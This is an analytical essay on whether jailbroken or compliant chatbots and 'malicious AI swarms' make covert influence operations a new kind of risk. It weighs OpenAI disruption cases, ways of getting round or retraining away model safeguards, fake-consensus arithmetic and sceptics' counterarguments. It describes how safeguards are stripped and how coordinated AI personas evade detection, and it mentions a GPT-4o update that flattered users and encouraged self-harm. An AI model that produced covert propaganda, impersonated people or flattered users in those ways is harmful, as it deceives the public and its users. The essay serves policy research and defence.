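# Jailbroken chatbots and large-scale misinformation: is anonymous, automated persuasion a distinct risk?

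## What a covert influence operation is, and how a chatbot comes to serve one

A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments and hired firms ran such operations long before language models existed, and some now use these models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce their material. Researchers disagree about whether this is a new kind of danger or a cheaper form of an old one.

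A case that became public in early 2026 shows what such work involves. Fifty-three online articles, many of them on African news sites, carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), linked the byline to a ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and edits from a manager. Investigators found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the Bergen library, and the author photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's networking profile. The articles typically praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The same user also wrote posts for Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets in several African countries.

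The articles in such an operation need not be false, so the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation" need careful definition. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. A man who forwards a wrong closing time for the polls in good faith is spreading misinformation, while the person who invented it to keep his neighbours at home was spreading disinformation.

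An influence operation is an activity defined by concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it by whether the people responsible hide their identity or intentions, and does not require that they say anything untrue. The campaign in that report promoted a supposed think tank whose website consisted largely of real scholarship copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up electricity bills, with links to genuine news stories. Many of those posts could have passed a fact-check because the deception was about who was speaking, so a chatbot that refused only to write falsehoods would have done little to hinder the operation.

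### What the work took before language models

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, is the usual example of what an influence operation needed when people did all the writing. A US grand jury indicted it in February 2018 for interfering in American politics. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked on the "translator project", the unit that dealt with the American public. They ran hundreds of social media accounts under stolen or invented identities, bought political advertisements and paid real Americans to stage rallies. According to the full indictment, which the BBC published in *Russia-Trump inquiry*,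 staff also worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and used lists of American holidays to time their posts. By September 2016, the wider project, which also had Russian and other foreign audiences, had a budget of over $1.25 million a month. These are allegations by prosecutors, who did not claim in the indictment that the agency changed the outcome of the election.

Most of that effort went into finding writers, people who could write convincingly in another language, accounts to post from, and an audience. A language model can take over much of the writing and translating. Wei and colleagues list studies in which models fabricate news articles, rewrite existing claims, adapt them to other languages and places, invent personas and produce comments. Operators also use models for office work. The people behind the data-centre posts used ChatGPT to polish their work reports and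 tidy their spreadsheets.

A model can only partly help with accounts. It can give a fake person a biography and a consistent voice, and it can keep up that person's side of a conversation. Some researchers expect operators to also deploy AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep separate identities and pursue one campaign goal together. But operators still have to keep platforms from detecting and removing their fake accounts, and they have to attract followers.

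A model is least able to supply an operation with followers. OpenAI found a Russian-linked user who had generated seven short posts from a single prompt, six of which then appeared on different accounts on X. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six posts are a small sample, but they came from one batch, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, in which case the model reduces the smaller expense.

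Influence operations that use AI still employ people. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described a programme of online harassment and propaganda that used AI for monitoring, translation and writing but still had 300 operators in a single province. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, but its investigators found online activity that matched some of them.

The worry about automated propaganda predates all of these cases. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues described it at length in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which followed a workshop in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. They expected the low cost of generated text to attract more propagandists and let campaigns grow. They also thought campaigns would become harder to spot, since copied-and-pasted messages had often exposed earlier ones, and they raised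 the possibility of propaganda delivered by personal chatbots. They called their work inherently speculative, and it is better read as an early statement of the concern than as evidence for it.

### Three routes to a compliant model

Developers try to stop this kind of use with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account rules that make a model refuse harmful requests. An operator wants a compliant model, one that does as the operator asks. This could be a jailbroken model, whose safeguards somebody has bypassed or trained away, or a model that was never inclined to refuse. Either serves the operator about equally well, but which one the operator uses greatly affects what the developer can see.

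Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and answers over the internet. It can serve an operation simply by failing to refuse. Sometimes the user has defeated the safeguards. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time when they had ten attempts. But in many of OpenAI's published cases, the requests look like ordinary office work. A journalist and a covert operator might ask for the same opinion piece on Angolan politics in the same words, so refusals in these cases tend to be patchy. In the data-centre case, ChatGPT wrote the comments about electricity prices but declined to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

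The developer of a hosted model can read requests and answers, connect accounts that behave alike, and close them. This is how OpenAI saw the manager's notes on the Godsin articles and later read the data-centre team's own account of its aims. However, the developer cannot see what users do outside its service. The Godsin user also seems to have used Google's Gemini, and OpenAI would have seen only what the user brought back from it to ChatGPT. With the batch of seven posts, OpenAI could match the wording but could not establish how the text got from its user to the accounts on X.

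Further training can also make a model compliant by undoing the training that taught it to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Some companies let customers adapt a model on the company's own servers, where staff can watch for abuse and refuse the job, but a developer cannot see someone retraining a downloaded copy. The developer may find the altered model later if whoever made it posts it publicly, and the hosting site can then remove it, but copies people have already saved will still work.

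The remaining route is to run an open-weight model on private machines, altered or not. This often overlaps with retraining, since an operator can download a model that somebody else has already altered. Even an unaltered model runs outside the developer's account rules and the checks that a hosted service applies to each request, and the developer knows little about its private use beyond the download count. Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

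An operator who switches to a privately run model also loses little quality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, and much older systems could already write short political comments.

One case shows how the routes combine. In October 2025 the user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user mentioned trials of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm the trials, and it learned of them only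 because the user put the reports into ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts.

That is a reason to be cautious about the public record. Developers publish what they can see, so hosted models are bound to be over-represented. The use of private models comes to light mainly through an operator's carelessness or through traces on the operator's own websites, as with CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of imitation news sites. OpenAI also has an interest in how its own product appears in these reports. Still, private models have not entirely replaced hosted ones. The operators in the data-centre case were probably in China, where OpenAI does not offer its service, but they used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why.

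### Measuring what the model adds

An operator may go ahead with a campaign after a model refuses to help. The difference the model would have made is usually called uplift, meaning what an operator achieves with a model beyond what they could have achieved with the best available alternative.

uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative

Suppose a team publishes 500 usable posts a day with a model. If it could have published 350 on the same budget with freelance writers and translation software, the uplift is 150 posts a day, not 500.

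Uplift depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison. For a jailbroken hosted model, the alternative may well be an open-weight model that complies without a jailbreak. The uplift from the jailbreak could then be close to zero, even if the uplift from language models in general is large. Uplift also depends on which result is measured. An extra 150 posts that nobody reads increase output but not influence. In the Takaichi case, uplift can't be calculated because only one of the two campaigns needed for the comparison took place.

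The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies a closely related idea, marginal risk, to decisions about releasing open-weight models. Marginal risk is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The report also notes a weakness in this approach, which is that small increases can add up. Each release in a series might look harmless compared with the one before, while the last is far more useful to a propagandist than anything that existed before the series began.

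### Four questions that run together

Arguments about chatbots and propaganda often confuse four questions: whether an operator can get the content made, whether it changes readers' minds, whether anybody reads it, and whether investigators can find out who made it. Even if the answer to one is yes, we can infer very little about the others.

Tests of refusal, for instance, measure only whether a model will produce harmful content. They give a compliance rate, the share of test requests that the model fulfils, and a model could score 100 per cent while writing propaganda that convinces no one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that in experiments AI systems are often at least as effective as non-expert people at changing others' views, and that evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. People who sign up for an experiment have already agreed to read the message, so the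 experiments don't show whether a covert account could get anyone to read its posts.

Investigators often measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI placed the Godsin operation at the low end of Category 4, breakout into mainstream media, because news sites had published the articles. Yet of the operation's Facebook pages whose audience OpenAI describes, the largest had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. The category is based on where the material spread and doesn't measure how many people read it or what they thought afterwards.

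Finding the maker, or attribution, means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who runs an operation and for whom. Investigators may establish one without the other. OpenAI judged that the data-centre posts were likely the work of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. A second group of accounts in the same investigation criticised American tariffs. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely in China and were serving the Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution they belonged to. It banned both groups, because closing an account requires much less evidence than naming the client.

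## The case that automated, anonymous persuasion is a new kind of risk

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes the best-known argument that language models create a new kind of danger. It relies on the fact that when nobody can establish who runs a set of accounts, readers cannot tell how many people are behind them. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, and some of them have since refined the argument in other papers.

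Schroeder and colleagues begin with an operation that seems to have achieved little. In 2016, 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the Internet Research Agency's posts, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't blame this entirely on technical shortcomings, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think human labour held the operation back, because people cost money, work slowly and can revise a message only so often, and language models loosen all of these limits.

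### From cheap text to one operator with many voices

The argument starts with volume, since an operator who no longer pays for each post can publish far more of them. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, found that AI had already made real campaigns faster and larger. Greater volume and lower cost alone would not make the danger new.

Models also vary their wording, which removes the copied text that gave earlier campaigns away. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes the older problem as a trade-off between scale and stealth, because large campaigns needed templates that made them easier to detect. An operator whose model can phrase one claim in many ways no longer has to choose between the two. Accounts that also use local slang and post at irregular hours lose much of the synchrony that older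 detectors pick up.

People tend to discount messages from strangers, even when the wording varies. Memory and conversation are supposed to overcome this. An account with a record of its own past posts can present the same job, home town and opinions for months, reply to people who disagree, and gather followers before it says anything political. In the 2025 preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues compare older botnets to megaphones that repeat one script, and the new accounts to conversationalists that learn from feedback.

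The last step is to coordinate all these personas for one operator. A fake nurse in one forum and a fake retired soldier in another can take the same view of a bill for seemingly different reasons, and like each other's posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to plant a story in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support on every side.

A malicious AI swarm has been defined as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to people and platforms, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) later made the idea easier to test. It treats these five properties as matters of degree and explicitly excludes floods of generated text and sets of accounts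 that repost on a timetable.

Their October 2026 paper sorts AI-assisted campaigns into levels. At the lowest, people use a model to write, translate or vary their posts. At the next, they direct a set of false personas with distinct identities. At a higher level, agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision. At the highest, which the paper calls speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Godsin articles and the data-centre posts belong to the lower levels, since people appear to have decided what to say and when.

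### Ten witnesses who are really one

A more efficient troll farm could also have cheap text, varied wording and durable personas. Coordination matters more because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. If one passer-by says a bridge is closed, we may doubt it, but if ten say so separately, we take another road. That inference is sound as long as the ten did not get the story from the same source.

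Suppose a rumour says that a polling station turned voters away, and a reader puts the odds of its being true at 1 to 100. Ten people were at the station. If the rumour is true, each has a 60 per cent chance of posting about it. If it is false, each has a 30 per cent chance of posting it anyway, out of confusion or spite. A single post is twice as likely if the rumour is true, so it doubles the odds. Ten independent posts double them ten times:

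1/100 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/100, or about 10 to 1

The reader should now be about 91 per cent sure. But suppose that one operator wrote all ten posts, and would have written them whatever happened at the station. The posts then carry no information, so the claim still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being true, but a reader who mistakes the ten accounts for ten people will be about 91 per cent sure of it. One post from a supposed witness would have moved the reader only from about 1 per cent to 2.

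Suspicion is a poor remedy. Imagine a more careful reader who allows a 1 per cent chance that one operator controls all ten accounts. Ten real witnesses would rarely all post, even about something true, whereas the operator's accounts always would. Once the reader weighs both possibilities, the ten posts are only slightly more likely if the rumour is true:

(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.01) ≈ 1.6

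This reader stays below 2 per cent, which is about right if the accounts are fake but far too low if ten real voters saw the doors close. The numbers are invented, and a reader who knew some of the witnesses would do better, but the example shows how a small chance of fakery can make honest agreement nearly worthless as evidence. Schroeder and colleagues similarly worry that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads doubt, and that people will dismiss real users as bots.

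The risk is social as well as factual. A person may keep their opinion of a law but stop voicing it if everyone else seems to disagree. In the City St George's release *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, Andrea Baronchelli, one of the *Science* authors, describes a shift from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* likewise identifies the central risk as the illusion that everyone is saying something, which can influence people even when they dispute the individual claims.

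*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments on how well people check where agreement comes from. Participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it traced back to a single source as when it came from independent primary sources. This is good evidence for the psychological premise, and it dates from three years before ChatGPT's release. A covert swarm would also hide the common source, making it even harder for readers to check.

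Experiments with AI agents give the premise more mixed support. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people who discussed social issues with several agents felt more pressure to agree, and shifted further towards the agents' views, than people who talked to one. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that participants changed their attitudes more when they first saw another agent accept the argument than when that agent resisted it, and concluded that adding agents was not enough without the right roles. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), agents changed the shared conventions that groups of people settled on, but the effect did not rise steadily with the proportion of agents.

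Ten accounts usually produce more posts than one, so their advantage in these studies might come mostly from repetition rather than from the appearance of ten people. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated the two effects in a simulated social network. Twelve model-driven users saw sixty hostile posts in total, either all from one account or spread across four. On a scale from −3 to +3, the four accounts moved opinion by 0.06 points more than the single account among smaller models and 0.04 points less among larger ones, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

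That result should lower confidence that the number of accounts matters by itself. But the users in the simulation were language models, which may not be influenced by what others around them think, and all four hostile accounts used the same argument. A real operator could give each persona a different argument and audience. This evidence doesn't include the experiment that would settle the question, which would use human audiences and hold exposure equal.

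### What anonymity adds

Four speakers might urge voters to reject a new tax: the head of a business federation speaking under their own name, a paid troll posing as a retired teacher, a labelled chatbot on the campaign's website, and a covert swarm of automated accounts.

| Speaker | Reputation at stake | Who answers for a lie | What readers can discount | Voices a reader counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
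| Named advocate | The advocate's and the federation's | The advocate, in public or in court | A known interest in lower taxes | One |
| Paid troll | None under the false name | The troll or employer, if somebody exposes them | Nothing, unless the persona slips | A few per employee |
| Open chatbot | The campaign's | The campaign | The label and the campaign's name | One, however many people use it |
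| AI swarm | None, since the operator can replace a persona | The operator, if anyone can find them | Nothing, unless a persona slips | Hundreds or thousands |

Automation increases the number of fake people each real person can run. Anonymity alone isn't new, since paid trolls already have most of its benefits. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, describes one operator speaking "through thousands of masks". Fewer people probably know about the deception, too. Any of the Internet Research Agency's hundreds of employees could have talked, whereas a campaign with three staff gives investigators fewer potential sources.

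Sanctions also tend to come late. Researchers placed undisclosed AI personas in live debates on Reddit, a discussion site, without the consent of the people they argued with. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the agents' tactics, the experiment had already finished by the time of the outcry. Reddit banned the accounts and its chief legal officer condemned the project, but an anonymous campaign might leave no identifiable team to hold responsible.

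The claim that readers lose a useful cue is somewhat overstated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a news article on 3,861 people and found that an AI label made it seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy it described.

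A swarm might therefore not gain much by hiding only that a machine wrote its messages. These labels did not tell readers who had paid for the message, or that the last ten people who seemed to agree with it were really one person. The independence argument depends on these facts, and the two experiments do not test what happens when readers learn them.

Posts under real names aren't necessarily independent either. Kunst and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which real people post machine-written messages from their own verified accounts. A central organiser issues an instruction, and software turns it into a different message for each supporter, in that supporter's style. One commercial product of this kind, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Because readers see real people posting but not the organiser, they can wrongly conclude that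 the posters reached their views separately.

Kunst and colleagues also take seriously the argument that such tools let ordinary people pool their influence against elites whom the platforms already favour. A trade union does something similar when it emails its members a draft letter to send to a politician, but a politician who receives five hundred identical letters knows that they were coordinated.

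### What has happened and what is still a forecast

Operators already do what the premises about volume and variation describe. For example, the Russian-linked user generated posts for several accounts with a single prompt.

Evidence for large sets of durable personas is patchier. Marcus and colleagues cite a Russia-linked bot farm as a sign that swarms are not hypothetical. In July 2024, the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted the farm, which used 968 X accounts to impersonate Americans. The case shows AI-assisted impersonation at scale, but to call it a swarm under the stricter definition of October 2026, investigators would also have to show that the accounts adapted and divided up the work with little human direction.

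Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, come closer to the full design. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Kunst and colleagues say the documents describe a system that collects data, profiles political targets and generates content. Internal documents are better evidence than advertising, but they are still weak evidence of how well a system works.

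In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which models translate and produce content in volume while people supply judgement, local knowledge and access to accounts. Their examples come from Mali and Ethiopia, where a fully automated campaign would be less convincing because models perform worse in many African languages. But the same weakness hampers automated moderation, and an attacker can compensate for it by hiring a local speaker.

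The political consequences are even more conditional. The *Science* paper presents its pathways of harm as conditional claims, with much depending on whether platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Two of those pathways don't require a swarm to persuade anyone. In one, thousands of personas harass a journalist or official, who may withdraw from public life before anyone can show that the anger was fake. In the other, swarms contaminate the text used to train future models. The paper cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that software gathering training data will collect them. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns move public opinion.

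### The proposed remedies

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, but do not expect to stop them altogether. They also raise several of the objections below.

| Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits | Genuine protest movements also post in bursts, and swarms can imitate them |
| Optional "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts | Swarms could file false reports against their opponents |
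| Simulated swarms to test the detectors | Simulated users may not respond as people do |
| Openly labelled AI agents that answer a detected campaign | A government could use them to suppress dissent |
| Proof that an account belongs to a real person | Real people can post a campaign's messages |
| An independent "AI Influence Observatory" to publish evidence | It would depend on data that platforms control |
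| Access to platform data for outside researchers | It could expose users' private information |
| No advertising revenue from swarm content | A state-funded operator does not need the revenue |
| Persuasion tests for leading AI models | Tests of one model can miss what many agents do together |
| Teaching people to recognise manipulation | Alert readers may come to distrust everyone |

Monitoring fits the independence argument best, because it looks for hidden coordination without requiring anyone to judge what is true. It also has some early support. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted machine-written campaigns in real data and recovered them by combining a text detector with patterns across users, times and topics. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the method flagged growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.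 These detections are harder to verify than those in the planted test, because there was no record of which election posts were actually machine-written or coordinated.

Proof of personhood would address the root of the problem by limiting how many people one operator could pretend to be. Schroeder and colleagues favour a credential that confirms someone is a unique human without revealing which one. They worry that governments might demand real names instead. They cite research from Egypt, where the anonymity that hides covert operators also protected opponents of the regime, who used accounts without personal details and deleted posts that had called people to protest.

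According to the paper, neither platforms nor politicians can be trusted to ensure that these measures are adopted. Platforms can profit from fake accounts that inflate their engagement figures, while politicians often spread a lot of misleading material themselves and could use a badly written mandate against platforms they dislike. The 2025 preprint proposed an observatory backed by the United Nations. The version published in *Science* replaced it with a network of universities, charities and multilateral bodies that would publish evidence and leave enforcement to national and regional regulators.

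## The case that the danger is overstated

Sceptics agree that language models make misleading text easier to produce, but doubt that this changes much, because propagandists already had plenty of it. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, is the best-known version of this case. It examined three common fears, that generative AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader, and concluded that existing research suggested modest effects at best. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) extended the argument after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote.

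### Supply and demand

Making something cheaper to produce increases consumption only if people previously wanted more of it than they could get. Simon, Altay and Mercier see no sign of such unmet demand for misinformation. It already costs little to produce, readers rarely have to pay for it, and much of it goes unnoticed. Anyone who wants a false story that flatters their side can find one, and almost any will do, because the details matter less than the narrative they support. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand depends on readers' circumstances.

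The average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. They tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and many of them go looking for it.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that AI can help reliable news outlets, and that misinformation is too rare to benefit more overall. They put the threshold at 20 to 100, meaning that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same range. Suppose someone reads 100 news stories a month, of which two are misleading. If AI makes misleading stories 50 per cent more appealing, that person reads one more of them. Reliable stories need to become only about 1 per cent more appealing to gain one reading as well:

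reliable stories / misleading stories = 98 / 2 = 49

The same sum gives 19 if five stories in 100 are misleading, and 99 if only one is.

This wrongly treats all stories as interchangeable. An extra accurate article about interest rates doesn't help a voter who has just read a false report that the local polling station is closed. The exposure studies also generally measure visits or links to websites known for false stories, so they would miss the Chinese operators who posed as Americans and linked to genuine news about data centres. Someone could see almost no misinformation by this measure and still read many comments posted under invented identities.

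The argument is weaker where supply was scarce. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay later accepted that AI-generated content could have more impact in "data voids", subjects or places about which little else is available, although they saw no reason for it to do better there than human-written content. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also think the fears are probably exaggerated, but they expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from making production easier for actors with fewer resources. Cheap text might matter much more to a provincial party boss or a small consultancy than to the Internet Research Agency, which could already pay for hundreds of employees.

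### Getting anyone to look

A message has no effect until somebody sees it, and Simon and Altay call getting it seen the main bottleneck. A political post has to compete with entertainment and, before an election, with many other political messages. Campaigns in the 2024 US presidential race spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising alone. A language model makes it cheaper to write to a particular voter but not to reach that voter.

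Simon and Altay raise the same objection to personalised propaganda. An operator needs current, accurate information about each person and a way to reach them. People also tend to dislike messages that seem too closely tailored. In the experiments they cite, messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive on average than its untailored ones.

But some operators get attention without paying for each reader. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) present an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The campaign invented stories about luxuries bought by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, then used social media influencers to spread them in communities inclined to believe them. Warren, Linvill and their co-authors tracked 11 of these stories on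 X by counting posts that contained both Zelenskyy's name and a telltale word such as "Cartier", which almost nobody had used in connection with him before. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of all posts about him.

The invented story about a shopping trip drew a lot of attention. However, the figure is a share of posts rather than of readers, and a keyword count also includes posts debunking the story. Storm-1516 also relied on human influencers to spread its stories. The study is good evidence that covert campaigns can get past the attention bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether AI helps them do so.

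Chatbots may give false stories another way to reach people who get their news from a few trusted sources. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a case from the 2026 midterms in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims. Simon and Altay find it reassuring that most people rely on a few trusted sources, but if a chatbot becomes one of them, a planted story can reach someone who would never have followed the account that first posted it. To know how much this matters, we would need to know how many people received the false answers and whether they believed them.

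### Changing minds on a large scale

The sceptics' best evidence comes from political advertising. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine further experiments by the same researchers also found an average effect of zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. If campaigns with large budgets and good voter data achieve so little, an unknown account seems unlikely to do better.

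Simon and Altay argue that these results occur because most voters already have party loyalties, group identities and interests, and judge a new claim by whether it fits what they know and whether they trust its source. New information does change their beliefs, but usually only slightly.

These experiments provide less evidence about covert accounts than they seem to. Advertisements have declared sponsors, so advertising experiments do not test what happens when apparently unconnected people seem to agree. Voters are also hard to persuade in general elections, but they may have much weaker opinions about a local referendum or a candidate for minor office they have never heard of.

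An operation may not need to change anyone's mind to have an effect. Linvill told Jackson that Storm-1516 tries to change what people talk about, which can influence politicians who mistake the conversation for public opinion. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could in principle damage public debate without changing votes, but they doubt that it will while people keep turning to trusted outlets. This seems to me the weakest part of their case, because a story can dominate discussion among politicians and journalists without most voters reading it.

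Skeptics also point out that the predicted AI disaster did not arrive in 2024. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the Future of Free Speech project, cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI altered election results in countries including Britain and France. There were incidents, such as the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the catastrophe some people feared did not happen but warn against mistaking this for stability. The record counts against the most dramatic forecasts, but it cannot rule out smaller effects, since a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race and still be too small for researchers to detect.

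DiResta takes a middle position. She accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open its effect on public opinion. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who had Anthropic's Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to churn out articles. In an earlier essay, Goldstein and DiResta warned against confusing effort with engagement, since most of the campaigns OpenAI and Meta had exposed by then had little impact.

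DiResta and the sceptics largely agree about what operators can now produce. Simon and Altay also predict that the effects will remain small, but they base much of that prediction on older forms of persuasion. DiResta's more cautious view fits the evidence better, at least until somebody measures the effects of covert campaigns directly.

### Better fakes for people who already agree

Making misinformation look better adds little if the audience is not fussy. Propagandists have had photo-editing software for decades, yet they often just put a false caption on an old picture, because that is good enough for people who like the message. Too much polish can even make a video look staged. Simon and Altay also argue that the source matters more than production quality. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will persuade more people than a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make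 the stranger more trustworthy.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, supports the point about quality but draws a less comforting conclusion from it. It reports that Indian creators could use AI openly without making their political messages less persuasive. The most serious concern was the use of AI to make a favoured narrative dominant, by planting it, amplifying it or distracting people from its rivals. Crude material is good enough for this. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy recall that researchers had expected generative AI to make operations more sophisticated, as well as faster and larger.

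The claim about sources has a weakness too, because an operator can fake the source as well as the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign built around invented journalists. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the operators created at least seven of them and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. This gave the articles the credibility of real publications, but many still attracted few comments or reactions.

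### Conversation and agents

Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote mainly about published articles, posts and images, which readers either notice or ignore. In a footnote, they raised the possibility that chatbots posing as real people might befriend large numbers of users and then feed them misinformation, but they called this entirely speculative and set it aside. Researchers who warn about AI swarms now fear something very similar, so the 2023 article cannot settle the dispute over swarms.

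In 2025, Simon and Altay discussed relationships with AI, although mostly with companions that users know to be artificial. Their main argument is that people rarely change their political views much to match a long-term partner's, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot to have more success. The comparison is clever but not very strong. As Simon and Altay note themselves, people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves few disagreements over which either could persuade the other. Few spouses campaign to change their partner's views, either. And knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't protect a user from an account that pretends to be human.

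Skeptics accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, for example about conspiracy theories and vaccines, but they object that experimenters paid people to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) concludes that conventional campaigning is currently much easier to scale up than persuasion by chatbot, but that this may change.

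The sceptics' arguments therefore carry over to conversation and agents to different degrees.

| Argument about one-way posts | Does it carry over? | What evidence would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| False content was never scarce | Only partly, since patient individual replies were always expensive | Whether exposure grows fastest in languages and places that previously had little such content |
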